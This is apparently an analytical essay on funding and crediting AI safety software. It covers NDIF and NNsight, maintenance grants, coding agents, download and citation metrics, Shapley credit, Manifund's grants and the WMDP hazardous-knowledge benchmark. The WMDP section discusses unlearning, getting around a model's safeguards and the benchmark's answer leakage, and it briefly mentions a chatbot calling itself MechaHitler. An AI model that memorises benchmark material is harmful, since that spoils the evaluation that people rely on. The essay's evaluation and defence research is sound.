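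### How public science pays for shared software

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The grant covers shared computing, a free programming library called NNsight and a national training programme. HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million by August 2025 and that the project runs until April 2028.

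NDIF gives researchers access to the insides of models that are too large for them to run. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give the example of a 530-billion-parameter model, which needs about a terabyte of memory spread across many chips. They examined 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 percent of those since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 percent. More capable open models were already available, so researchers probably used weaker ones partly because the stronger ones were hard to run.

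With NNsight, a researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer and sends it to NDIF, which runs it on a copy of the model that is already loaded. Several people's experiments can use the same copy, so each group avoids the cost of hosting one. The cost per user falls as more people join, but eventually they have to wait for each other, as they would with a shared telescope but not with free software.

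NSF is funding NDIF through its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which specialises in research computing. The project therefore probably didn't have to compete directly with individual studies, as a tool does when it applies to an AI safety fund. NDIF's publicly funded library, NNsight, competes with TransformerLens, whose maintenance the Long-Term Future Fund and Manifund supported, so a funder considering another such grant should check what NNsight already does. NDIF now offers free remote access and counts 32 papers that used its resources or NNsight.

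The best evidence on the effects of maintenance funding comes from Germany, where the government's Sovereign Tech Fund pays for work on widely used free software through contracts that start at €50,000. In *Measuring the Invisible*, Domenech Burin (2026) studied four early recipients, including the data-transfer program curl and the main package index for the Python language. The study compares each funded project with a weighted combination of unfunded projects whose activity closely matched it before the funding arrived. Any later difference in activity is the estimated effect of the funding.

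The funded projects had significantly more code changes and new issue reports than their comparisons, but not significantly more contributors, releases or closed issues. The increase in code changes is some evidence against complete crowding out, in which the money only replaces work that volunteers and companies would have done anyway. It is far from conclusive, because the study covers only four projects and Domenech Burin works for the agency that runs the fund. More code changes also don't necessarily make software more useful. The lack of a significant increase in contributors is a warning for funders who hope that a temporary grant will make a project self-sufficient.

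The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative spent more than this on software for biology but learned less about what the spending achieved. Its own review, *Insights and Impact From Five Cycles of Essential Open Source Software*, covers 193 grants worth $51.8 million in total, averaging about $268,000 each. It reports that scientists mention and cite the funded software extensively, but this is weak evidence that the grants helped, because the programme chose software that was already popular. For example, yearly mentions of the image-analysis program ImageJ/Fiji rose roughly tenfold between 2013 and 2022, but the programme only started in 2019.

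According to the review, maintainers of mature projects felt able to handle the technical problems themselves but wanted help with managing the project, attracting contributors and keeping it going. A funder who pays only for new features would not meet these needs.

In May 2026 the team behind that programme started a successor with several donors. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Open Source for Science Fund Launches to Power AI-Driven Discovery* (2026) announced $20 million from the research organisation Biohub and the health foundation Wellcome. The fund offers up to $250,000 for specialised tools and up to $1 million for widely used libraries. Pooling money is a sensible response to the problem that held up Inspect Evals, because donors who commit together can't each wait for the others. The fund is starting with the life sciences, and AI safety seems to have no equivalent dedicated to software.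 Resolution's planned budget for shared infrastructure, for instance, comes from a single donor's grant.

### What coding agents change

All these calculations depend on what software costs, and Neuronpedia's developers have found that AI coding agents make it much cheaper to write. As early as March 2025, Lin described how one prompt to Claude Code produced a working new app with no corrections. But the app used Neuronpedia's existing components, which years of earlier grants had helped pay for.

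No 2026 study seems to measure how much agents have reduced the cost of research software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which is about software in general, distinguishes building a program from integrating it with other systems, verifying it and supporting it. Agents may make it easier to turn a stated need into a working program, but someone still has to decide what the program should do and check that it does it.

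This distinction matters for the 40 groups, who could now each ask an agent for a private version of the library. The shared one costs each group $2,250 per year. If the agent's work costs $500 per year, a private version is cheaper only if checking and repairs cost less than $1,750, which buys about five working days at the maintainer's rate of pay. That is plenty for a script that draws charts, but probably not enough for a library that has to run dozens of models correctly, given the errors that Neuronpedia's team found in other interpretability programs. Agents can also reduce the cost of the shared library, to $1,125 per group per year if they let the maintainer work half-time.

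Early evidence on how much maintenance agent-written code needs is mildly encouraging. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files written by agents with 508 written by people from the same 100 software projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many later changes, and the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Fewer of those changes were bug fixes and more were new features. However, developers may have left the agents' code alone because they found it hard to understand or because nobody was using it.

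People also made 83 percent of the later changes to the agents' files, so code that was cheap to produce still needed human maintainers. The agents in the study dated from December 2024 to July 2025, and today's are much better, so that share may already have fallen. A related study that Coefficient Giving helped fund, *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), found that agents' code can affect later maintenance and called for tests that measure more than whether an agent completes its immediate task.

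Agents can also add to maintainers' work by filing worthless issues that someone has to read before dismissing. Domenech Burin notes that AI-generated noise in issue trackers has made the number of new issues harder to interpret.

Private versions would also make results harder to compare. If two groups used their own versions of a test and got different scores for the same model, they would have to work out whether their code caused the difference. AISI staff told Arcadia that Inspect Evals helped them keep experiments consistent, and the American institute based its version of the Cybench hacking benchmark on the library's copy. But users also said they didn't fully trust some of the evaluations and were each checking them themselves. One careful check by the maintainers could replace many of these, and such checks become more valuable as agents produce more code that nobody has examined.

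Coding agents change the cost of hosting a tool less than its other costs. An agent may write better software for sharing a large model among many users, but someone still has to pay for the chips that run it.

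## Crediting a tool with the research it made possible

The argument for hiring a maintainer relied on an invented figure, the $5,000 a year that each of 40 research groups gained from a free library. A funder who wants that figure for a real library will mostly find counts of downloads, stars and citations, which show roughly how much attention a tool gets. To know the tool's impact, the funder also has to know how the research would have gone without the tool.

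### Downloads and stars

PyPI, the main index of Python packages, doesn't display download counts, partly because they are highly inaccurate, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*. The counts miss people who reuse a saved copy, and anyone can inflate them with a script. A logging fault also made counts from before late July 2018 about ten times too low. The guide's example is pytest, a program for testing software, which had about 26 million downloads in 30 days. Most of these were probably machines reinstalling it automatically. A research group whose system downloads a library every hour adds 720 downloads in a 30-day month, while a researcher who installs it once and uses it every day for a year adds one.

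GitHub, the website where most free software projects keep their code, lets users give a project a star, similar to a like on social media. *Social Proof is in the Pudding* (2026) explains that some people use stars as bookmarks and others use them to show approval to their followers. Neither use requires running the software. Some stars are also for sale. In *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024) found 6.0 million suspected fakes from July 2019 to December 2024. Most promoted malicious software, but AI projects were common among the other beneficiaries. Safety researchers have little reason to buy stars today, but they would have one if funders started rewarding stars.

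The number of other programs that depend on a tool is a better measure, because it counts only cases where someone built something with the tool. It can differ greatly from popularity. Mockus (2026), in *The Reciprocal Impact of Science and Software*, found a correlation of only 0.36 between projects' ranks by stars and by this kind of reuse, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One of the most reused packages can have a hundredth as many stars as one that fewer projects rely on.

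At least one funder seems to have supported a tool because of a count of the projects that depended on it. On the TransformerLens page on Manifund, Austin Chen thanked the commenter who had counted more than 500 dependent repositories and made a small donation. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists about $2,000 from Chen that August. But Chen couldn't tell from the count how many of those projects would have gone nearly as well with another library.

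### How often papers cite the software they use

Citations ought to be more informative, since a researcher who cites a library has usually used it, but researchers often leave software out of their reference lists. *Software Citation in Theory and Practice* (2018) reports that 32 of 40 research articles in *Nature* from early 2017 mentioned software, with an average of 6.5 packages per article. Ordinary citation counts don't include software that is only named in the text.

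Several groups have measured how often a mention of software comes with a formal citation (an entry in the reference list). Howison and Bullard examined biology articles from 2000 to 2010. Du, Cohoon and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding progress in software citation*, checked one mention in each of 210 newer articles from a collection on coronaviruses. Schindler and colleagues (2022), in *The role of software in science*, trained a program to find mentions in millions of articles.

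| Study | Sample | Formally cited |
|---|---|---|
| Howison and Bullard | 286 mentions in 90 biology articles | 31–43% |
| Du and colleagues | 210 mentions in 210 articles, most of them on COVID-19 | 18% |
| Schindler and colleagues | 11.8 million mentions in 3.2 million articles, mostly medical | About 5% to 40%, depending on the field |

Computer science was near the top of that last range, and nursing and dentistry were near the bottom. None of the studies sampled AI safety papers, but computer science is the closest field, so 40 percent may be a reasonable guess for a library like TransformerLens. It is probably too high as a share of all the papers that use the library, because these studies leave out papers that use software without naming it, as *Best practices in software citation* (Van-Lane, Broekgaarden and colleagues, 2026) points out.

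Even well-established software often goes uncited. *Improving Software Citation and Credit* (2015) reports that the paper describing DAOPHOT, an astronomy package, had 4,035 citations, while another 3,061 papers named the software without citing it. The gap was larger for software used with the VLA radio telescope. About 22,000 papers mentioned the telescope, but only 68 formally acknowledged AIPS and 59 acknowledged CASA, the two main packages for processing its data. Many of the 22,000 presumably only discussed other people's observations, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

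According to Van-Lane and colleagues, 84 to 89 percent of formal software citations point to an article instead of the software itself. These citations credit the article's authors but not people who joined the project later. TransformerLens has had four main maintainers, so a grantmaker would learn little about what the recent grants paid for from citations of its creator's work.

Van-Lane and colleagues want funders to accept more kinds of evidence, including downloads, stars and dependent projects. That would help people whose software is popular but rarely cited. But these counts don't distinguish between a user who saved an afternoon and one who couldn't have done the study without the software.

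### Sixty papers and one library

Suppose that 60 papers used a library over two years, that each had one author working full-time, and that the authors know how they would have managed without the library.

| Papers | Without the library | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Two more weeks of work each | 90 researcher-weeks |
| 10 | Two more months of work each | About 87 researcher-weeks |
| 5 | Never written | 5 papers |

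A naive count credits the library with all 60 papers that used it. Its counterfactual credit is the 5 papers that couldn't have existed without it, plus about 177 researcher-weeks saved, or roughly three and a half years of one person's work. If 40 percent of the papers cited the library, a citation search would find 24, which is too few to measure how widely it was used but almost five times the number that depended on it.

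The time saved can easily be worth more than the five papers. At $3,000 per researcher-week, it is worth $531,000, nearly three times the cost of paying the maintainer $90,000 a year for two years. On these figures, a funder could justify the maintainer's salary without knowing whether any of the papers was important, provided that the authors used their extra time well.

But this is the credit for having the library at all, and a maintenance grant pays only for its upkeep. If the library would have kept working for two thirds of the papers without maintenance, and the remaining third were typical, the maintainer saved only 59 researcher-weeks, worth $177,000, and made one or two papers possible. The grant would then roughly break even counting only the time saved.

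The result also depends on what other tools the researchers could have used. If a rival library could do everything after three days of learning, all 60 papers would still have appeared and the total saving would be 36 researcher-weeks, but a count of papers would still be 60. Other papers by the same researchers would also have taken the place of the five lost ones, so the loss is the difference in value between the two sets.

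### When two parties both claim the whole paper

None of the five papers would exist if either the library or their authors had been missing. The library and the authors therefore each get full counterfactual credit for five papers, which makes ten, although only five exist. If the papers had also needed donated computing power, the total would be fifteen.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids this double counting. To calculate it, one imagines the parties joining in every possible order, notes how much each adds on arrival, and takes the average. If the library arrives before the authors, it adds nothing until they turn up. If it arrives after them, it adds all five papers. Its share is therefore

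½ × 0 + ½ × 5 = 2.5 papers,

and the authors get the other 2.5. The same method gives the library half of the time it saved on the other 55 papers, or about 88 researcher-weeks.

Sempere argues in *Shapley values* (2019) that donors should use the Shapley value to assign credit because counterfactual credit can lead them to cooperate on the wrong projects. Suppose two donors with $1,000 each could either jointly fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of good or each fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. Under counterfactual credit, each donor can claim all 15 units for the joint project, since it needs both of them. If both choose it for that reason, they do 15 units of good in total instead of 20. The Shapley value credits each donor with 7.5 units for the joint project, so both choose the separate ones.

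This works only while both donors are still deciding. Once one donor has irrevocably paid $1,000 towards the joint project, the other's $1,000 would add 15 units there and only 10 elsewhere. A donor who still valued the joint project at 7.5 units would make the worse choice. Someone applying the Shapley value carefully would treat the first payment as fixed. Both methods then give the same answer, because only one donor is left to decide.

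A funder considering a grant should estimate the grant's counterfactual impact, given what others have already done and how they are likely to respond, because that impact is all the decision can change. The Shapley value, by contrast, could give a funder half the credit for a maintainer whom another foundation was certain to pay anyway. The likely response matters because funders deal with each other repeatedly, and if one always leaves others to pay, they may start doing the same.

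The Shapley value is more useful for splitting a bill or reporting past achievements. The regrantors who supported Inspect Evals while hoping that a larger funder would take over could have used it to propose a share of the cost to everyone who benefited. If all funders used it in their annual reports, the papers they claimed wouldn't add up to more than the number written. But someone still has to decide who counts as a party. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity reminds people to get vaccinated and a government provides the vaccines. The charity's credit falls from 250,000 people to about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies instead of one. Similarly, a library's share would fall from a half to a quarter if a paper's three indispensable authors counted separately instead of as one party.

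### Manifund's valuation of Timaeus

In August 2023 four of Manifund's regrantors gave a total of $143,000 to a six-month research project that became Timaeus, the group that later merged into Resolution. In *when you donate can matter more than where* (2026), Manifund calculated what that money would have earned if Timaeus had been a start-up:

1. Timaeus raised $599,700 from all its donors in 2023.
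2. Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million in 2026. Manifund attributes 20 percent of this, or $32 million, to Timaeus.
3. $32 million is about 53 times $599,700.
4. At 53 times its original value, the $143,000 stake would be worth $7.6 million.

Manifund's entire regranting budget to that point was $5.2 million, so it concluded that the value of this one grant would exceed the cost of the whole programme.

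This calculation responds to a reasonable complaint that nonprofit funders get little in return for the risk of going first. They often wait for each other instead, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". An investor who spots a good company early ends up with more money to invest. If good early grants similarly led to larger budgets, more money would go to people with good judgement and new projects would wait less. Jesse Hoogland, who founded Timaeus, said Manifund's support let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Manifund meant 20 percent as a cautious figure because it thought roughly half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus.

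Other parts of the calculation are less cautious. Of Resolution's $160 million, $52 million is conditional. Counting only the other $108 million reduces the stake to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the regranting budget. In addition, when a start-up raises money by issuing new shares, the earlier investors' portion shrinks. Manifund assumes Timaeus would have sold the same share of itself every year but doesn't reduce the original stake to account for this. If that share were 20 percent, sales in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the original stake from $7.6 million to $3.9 million.

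The main problem is that money raised measures what other funders believe rather than how much safer anyone has become, and better arithmetic wouldn't solve it. A company's price also depends on beliefs, but customers eventually confirm or refute them. Coefficient's grant pays mostly for work that Resolution hasn't done yet. Money is also a cost, so if two groups made the same discovery and one needed ten times as much funding, Manifund's method would assign that group ten times the value.

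Later funders' judgments are some evidence of quality, since Coefficient spent six weeks on the Resolution grant and had funded Timaeus before. But they aren't independent of the first grant. Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, an earlier Manifund review, reports Hoogland saying that Manifund's public backing had probably played a significant role in securing later money. Manifund's grant may therefore have helped cause the growth that Manifund now cites as proof that it chose well.

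One can also read the $7.6 million as a counterfactual claim. Manifund supplied about 24 percent of Timaeus's money in 2023, and $7.6 million is about 24 percent of $32 million. That figure would be right if the grant had made Timaeus's part of Resolution 24 percentage points more likely to exist, and if that part were worth $32 million more than whatever Coefficient would otherwise have funded. The record supports neither number. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its later funding anyway, and that the regrantors' main contribution was getting it started several months sooner and with more financial security. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's $455,000 did arrive later that autumn. A head start of a few months may well have been worth more than $143,000, but $7.6 million is hard to believe unless there was a real chance that Timaeus would never have started.

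This problem isn't limited to tools. Timaeus is a research group that studies how structure forms inside neural networks during training, and nobody knows how soon another group would have reached the same findings. But Richardson could at least name the question the original project was supposed to answer, which was whether this line of research was worth pursuing, and thought the answer had turned out to be yes. Someone reviewing Neuronpedia's first grant in the same way would have to look for its benefits in other people's papers.

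### Asking users, and paying afterwards

The most direct remedy is to ask a tool's users. Ought did this with Elicit, and users reported saving an hour or two a week. For a grant decision, the most useful questions are what users would have done without the tool and how much longer it would have taken. Their answers would fill in the table for the 60 papers, but they would be rough, because people are poor at imagining work they didn't have to do, and users who want a free tool to continue have a reason to praise it. A survey of current users also misses everyone who tried the tool and gave up on it.

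When a few users account for much of the benefit, a small survey can also miss them. If a funder surveyed 15 of the 60 authors, chosen at random, it would have a 22 percent chance of missing all five whose papers depended on the library. The survey would still give a decent estimate of the time saved on ordinary papers.

A case study can go into more detail. Its author can show which steps the tool replaced, and another researcher can try those steps without it. Johnny Lin offered Neuronpedia's funders six case studies in 2024. But a toolmaker who picks the cases will naturally pick the best ones. If the maintainer of the hypothetical library had three case studies to write, they would choose from the five papers that needed it most, and a reader might take those as typical of all 60. A funder can easily reduce this bias by choosing the papers at random. It could also ask a few researchers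 to repeat one standard experiment with the tool and with its closest rival, which would measure the time saved without relying on anyone's memory.

Milestone reports serve a narrower purpose, showing whether the grantee did the work. On Manifund, Bryce Meyer reported that the test version of TransformerLens 3 covered 90 percent of the ways people used the old version and could in theory support almost 5,000 models. Donors who had paid for a rewrite could compare this with what he had promised. The update form had questions about progress, next steps and what help he needed, but none about whose research had benefited, though one would have been easy to add.

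Retroactive funding postpones the decision until a funder can see whether the tool works and talk to people who have used it. Some enthusiasts want to use this idea to build impact markets, where investors pay for a project at the start and a funder buys the credit from them if it succeeds. According to Weinberg, funders in one such market were told to treat finished work like a proposal, adjusted for the probability of success. So if they would give $10,000 to a proposal with a one-in-four chance of succeeding, they should pay $40,000 for the finished success. These markets have been small. In a 2024 round connected with ACX Grants, investors put about $50,000 into 12 projects, while ACX Grants gave 33 projects $1.35 million directly.

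Paying later removes much of the uncertainty about whether anyone will use a tool, but the funder still has to estimate what users would have done without it. The toolmaker also has to cover living costs in the meantime, unless an investor or another donor takes the risk. Chen's first grant to Neuronpedia was possible partly because Lin had already built the website at his own expense.

A commenter on *when you donate can matter more than where* suggested a simpler way to reward early funders. If a small funder gives a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gives it $500,000, $50,000 of that would go back to the small funder, who could spend it on something else. Small funders would no longer have a reason to avoid projects that Coefficient was likely to support anyway. The Survival and Flourishing Fund already does something similar with its speculation grants, and another commenter expected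 Lightcone Commons to do so too.

Repayment avoids claims like the 53-fold return, because the early funder only gets its money back. But it still depends on the larger funder's opinion, so it would encourage small funders to back whatever Coefficient already likes. A library that only thirty people need would be unlikely to earn repayment, however much time it saved them. A retroactive payment based on those users' estimates would suit it better, and they could probably provide the estimates in an afternoon.

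## Why clear findings are easier to fund

A funder would need an afternoon to interview thirty users of a software library, but can read a paper's abstract in two minutes. That difference could lead grantmakers to favor findings even if they all thought tools were just as valuable. It is harder to show that this happens, because some of the best-documented grants went to work that few outsiders could assess.

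### What a paper does for a busy grantmaker

In an hour, a grantmaker can check whether a paper's experiment supports its main claim, or ask a specialist who has already read it. The paper is also easy to mention to a donor or the colleague who must approve the grant. And an applicant who has finished one good study will probably finish another.

Grantmakers are often short of time. Manifund argued in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's program officers and the Long-Term Future Fund's managers were often too busy to help grantees, though Manifund was promoting its own regrantors as an alternative.

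Suppose 100 people apply for grants and 20 of them would do good work. Twelve of those 20 have published a paper, and so have 12 of the other 80. Half of the 24 applicants with papers are worth funding, compared with only 8 of the 76 without. If a grantmaker can investigate only 24 people, it makes sense to pick the ones with papers, but this excludes 8 of the 20 good applicants even if the grantmaker has no objection to their work. People who maintain software will mostly be among the applicants without papers.

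Funders have decent reasons to favour clear findings. A vague claim can survive for years because critics can't say exactly what is wrong with it, as they can with a clear one. Clear results also persuade people who have no reason to trust the researchers, such as officials and the managers of AI companies. Even Oliver Habryka, who made some of the field's least legible grants, wanted more legibility from the Center for Applied Rationality. The center runs workshops on reasoning and received $150,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in April 2019. Habryka thought that evidence that convinced people with different viewpoints would let the center be more confident that its work had real effects.

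The objection is that some valuable work never looks valuable. *Illegible impact is still impact* gives the example of reading research forums, which can make a whole movement more effective even though the reader can hardly see the effect. Habryka also worried about going too far, because he thought standardised curricula and tests had damaged American schools by making them more alike, when most of the value came from exceptional cases. Hits-based funders have the same problem if the work that matters most is unusually hard to assess at the start.

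### Grants that rested on conversation

In its April 2019 round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $30,000 each to Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo for independent conceptual research. Kunapuli was studying how ecosystems survive mutations, hoping to clarify how an AI system could explore safely. Srinivasan wanted to prove what a given system can and can't represent. AlphaGo, for instance, can represent positions on a Go board but not a plan to take over the world. Girardo was looking for the basic mathematical elements of abstraction.

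Alex Zhu justified all three grants in nearly the same words, saying that the research directions were promising and that Zhu had learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the applicant. Researchers at MIRI, the AI safety nonprofit, would assess the quality of the work, but Zhu didn't say which researchers, when, or by what standard. A MIRI researcher had also recommended Girardo. Srinivasan had founded a software company with Zhu, so Zhu knew his abilities well but was not a neutral judge.

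Habryka supported a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, a doctoral student, although he doubted the research itself. Turner was working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects, which Habryka thought very unlikely to help with the core problems. But he admired how Turner studied in public and asked for criticism early, so Turner's public writing helped him as evidence about Turner rather than about the value of the research. Habryka also deferred to researchers he trusted who liked the results. Without their endorsement, he would probably have refused the grant or offered less.

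A finding also influenced the fund's decision to grant MIRI $50,000. MIRI's researchers had discovered an algorithm that assigns reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Habryka wasn't sure the result was useful, but it surprised him, and he took it as some evidence that MIRI's methods could make progress. He also trusted the staff enough to expect they would often be right even when he couldn't see why.

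These five grants came to $170,000, close to the $167,000 that the same round gave to three forecasting platforms. A fund that strongly preferred clear findings would probably not have spent so much on either group. Habryka also said he could have given more publicly defensible arguments for some of his grants, which counts against the claim too. But his remark shows that he knew which reasons would sound better. Less candid grantmakers may publish only those reasons, which would make legibility look more decisive than it was.

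The fund's portfolio also depended on who applied. After its next round, a forum commenter noticed that most of the independent safety researchers it supported had little or no online presence. Habryka replied that he was usually excited when someone who wrote publicly about the subject applied, but that few such people did. Zhu had found some of the grantees by networking, so the fund's unusual portfolio came partly from whom its managers knew. That bias is different from a preference for papers, but not obviously better.

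Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme, later made a more general case for research that is hard to assess. Kidd gave $25,000 through Manifund to PIBBSS, which supports exploratory research by academics from many fields. Kidd argued that most of this research might come to nothing, but some could be critical if AI progress turns out to be more sudden than Kidd expects, or if the usual safety methods fail. Kidd admitted not really knowing how to evaluate the research and preferred to leave that to PIBBSS.

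Kidd's main reservation was that PIBBSS might be moving towards mainstream interpretability. This could bring in more money, but Kidd thought it would be a mistake because the field needed somewhere for strange ideas. In Kidd's view, the large funders had already turned towards applied research and basic research with a clear use in policy, such as evaluations. Kidd's grant is therefore a counterexample to the claim that funders favour legible work, although Kidd believed this was broadly true of larger funders. Kidd still cited PIBBSS's track record, including Adam Shai's work on interpretability and Gabriel Weil's on making AI companies legally liable for harm.

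### Where a track record counted

The 2019 writeups also contain some evidence that visible work helps. Habryka was more hesitant about a $20,000 grant to Connor Flexman partly because he had seen no concrete evidence of Flexman's competence that outsiders could verify. He gave Tegan McCaslin $30,000 for AI forecasting research after only a brief look at her earlier work, and said that work wasn't the reason for the grant. But if she applied again for independent research, he would want to spend much longer reading what she had written, so a second grant would depend more on her results than the first did.

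Other funders' reasons fit this pattern. The Long-Term Future Fund turned down several past grantees because their results had been mediocre, and Coefficient Giving reportedly turned down Coordinal's software because the team had too little research experience. The second reason puts toolmakers at a disadvantage, since a good engineer may never have led a study. But a track record can include software as well as papers. Austin Chen backed Johnny Lin because of the apps Lin had released, and Manifund advises regrantors to "fund people, not projects", which can favour a proven programmer as easily as a proven scientist.

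New donors may rely more on outside signals than Zhu or Kidd did. *How not to fundraise from Anthropic staff* advises organisations to become "legibly excellent" to employees of AI companies, some of whom receive up to 20 unsolicited pitches a week. It recommends earning a high rating from evaluators these donors already trust, such as Coefficient Giving or Longview Philanthropy, and preparing a costed plan for growth. One commenter, who had succeeded with cold approaches, objected that this amounts to telling outsiders to satisfy existing gatekeepers first. The author, a donor adviser, conceded that it was convenient for an intermediary to recommend intermediaries.

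The advice comes mainly from experience in global health, and it concerns organisations more than individual findings. Many tools would still fit it poorly, because donors apparently like projects that could absorb two or three times as much money next year, whereas a library with one part-time maintainer may need the same modest salary every year. The article also counts a warm introduction as a form of legibility, which is close to the opposite of having work that strangers can assess. Several of the 2019 grantees got their money through such introductions.

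### WMDP, a tool that anyone can cite

One of Manifund's larger early grants paid for the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a tool that is about as easy to understand as a finding. It is a set of multiple-choice questions testing knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that could help someone plan an attack. Its builders wanted to measure this knowledge in AI models and to test unlearning, which means changing a trained model to remove particular knowledge. If unlearning works, a user who gets around the model's safeguards still can't get the dangerous knowledge from it.

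*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 test questions for AI models, which cost over $200,000 to develop, or roughly $50 each. The questions cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous facts or lies close to them, because publishing the dangerous facts themselves would have helped attackers. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. The version that later researchers use has 3,668 questions, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026). A model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be harmless because it may be unable to put the facts together.

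The case for the grant was easy to state. Manifund's *Removing hazardous knowledge from AIs* cites Alexander Pan's two first-authored papers at leading conferences and two papers that Nathaniel Li co-authored as an undergraduate. The regrantor, Dan Hendrycks, praised Pan's record and said the timing was good because the American standards agency NIST had just received orders to help develop standards for powerful AI models. The researchers asked for $280,000 but got $190,000 because that was all Manifund had left for its regrantors.

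Hendrycks disclosed a plan to help advise the project and ended up as one of the paper's two senior authors. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, is the first institution listed on it. Someone that involved is well placed to know whether a dataset is feasible, but also shares the credit if it succeeds. Rachel Weinberg approved the grant for Manifund as within its scope and didn't give a separate opinion on its value. Disclosing the conflict was much better than hiding it, but a second regrantor's opinion would have been worth having on a $190,000 grant.

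Li and colleagues developed an unlearning method called CUT alongside the WMDP dataset. The Center for AI Safety paper *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that CUT reduced models' scores on the dataset to random chance, which is 25 percent with four options, while hardly affecting their scores on a test of general knowledge. Funders and journalists can understand that result without using the dataset.

Other researchers took up the benchmark quickly and still use it. Manifund calls it the standard test of hazardous knowledge in unlearning research and lists the grant among its six best early ones. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) used it in September 2026 to test a new method. Model developers also use it to assess the risk of releasing a model. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a new model with three similar open models on the biology questions. The new model scored 78.1 percent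 and the others 83.2 to 86.4, which suggested that releasing it would add little to what attackers could already get.

Scores that high suggest the benchmark is close to saturation, as Cybench was by 2026. Saturation matters less for unlearning, where researchers want to see how far a score falls. A model that starts at 86 percent can drop 61 points before it reaches chance.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a more serious fault. Three models were given only the four possible answers to each of 1,273 biology questions, and all three still picked the right answer to 405 of them. If they had been guessing independently, they would have done so for about 20. The answers evidently contained clues, and a model that had forgotten all its biology but could still use those clues would score about 49 percent (the 405, plus a quarter of the other 868). So a fall to 25 percent may mean that an unlearning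 method has disrupted more than the knowledge it targeted, though weaker models may simply be worse at spotting the clues.

Researchers also have doubts about unlearning itself. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) warns that a model may rebuild dangerous abilities by combining harmless knowledge it retained. According to Manifund's *Evaluating the effectiveness of unlearning techniques*, that paper came from another project its regrantors supported. In the comments on *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*, someone who had worked on WMDP was glad to see researchers use it to question whether existing methods really remove knowledge. The tool has probably been more useful than the optimistic result published with it.

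Because the questions were public and the scores were simple, critics could find the fault, count the affected questions and publish a cleaner set of 868, which supports the case for legible findings. But the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* still used all 1,273 biology questions in 2026. The Manifund grant paid consultants to create the dataset but did not cover persuading later users to switch to a corrected version.

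Benchmarks are a counterexample to the idea that funders avoid tools because their value is hard to see. A benchmark gives its builders a paper and its funder scores to quote. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark* reports a grant of $2,937,000 for a single benchmark, made through the funder's benchmark call. A maintained library yields neither a paper nor scores. Upkeep, rather than tools in general, has trouble competing with findings for a busy funder's attention, and that includes the upkeep of benchmarks.

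### Legible and illegible problems

*Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Wei Dai, 2025) argues that solving legible safety problems could do harm. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and so are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system until the problem is solved. They may allow a release despite an illegible problem because they don't see it. Solving the legible problems could therefore bring forward the release of systems that still have the illegible ones. Dai would rather people made obscure problems legible, and suspects that funders neglect these problems for the same reason leaders do.

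WMDP looks like a poor investment by this standard, because Dai gives refusing to help terrorists build bioweapons as an example of a legible problem. One reader said the post made them care slightly less about protecting against such threats.

Several commenters questioned the assumption that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's Grok chatbot called itself MechaHitler. If companies release systems with obvious faults anyway, fixing those faults is worthwhile. Dai answered that the argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release. That answer keeps the argument valid, but funders would have to guess which problems those are, and a wrong guess could mean neglecting something urgent.

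Others thought legibility was a matter of degree, and that working on a half-understood problem is often a good way to make people understand it. Legibility also depends on the audience, because a danger that is obvious to safety researchers may be obscure to voters. John Wentworth worried less about early releases than about solutions that make hidden problems worse, and his main example was training models on human ratings. Another commenter thought Buck Shlegeris had made the same basic point in a 2023 talk.

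Dai's distinction applies only loosely to tools. Dai at first avoided giving examples of illegible problems, expecting most readers to dismiss them as unreal. A later list, *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, includes whether AI systems will be competent enough at philosophy to help with safety research. By contrast, a donor who has never heard of TransformerLens can understand within a minute why the library needs maintenance, so its maintainers mostly need someone to tell the donor.

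Tools can also do what Dai recommends. A good benchmark turns a vague worry into a number that an official can track from one model to the next. But someone first has to define the worry precisely enough to test it, and nobody has a set of correct answers to test against for the philosophical questions on Dai's list. General software is even harder to judge by Dai's standard, because the same library can help one researcher with a problem every company already recognises and another with a problem hardly anyone has noticed. A funder who accepted Dai's argument would have to find out what the library's users were working on.
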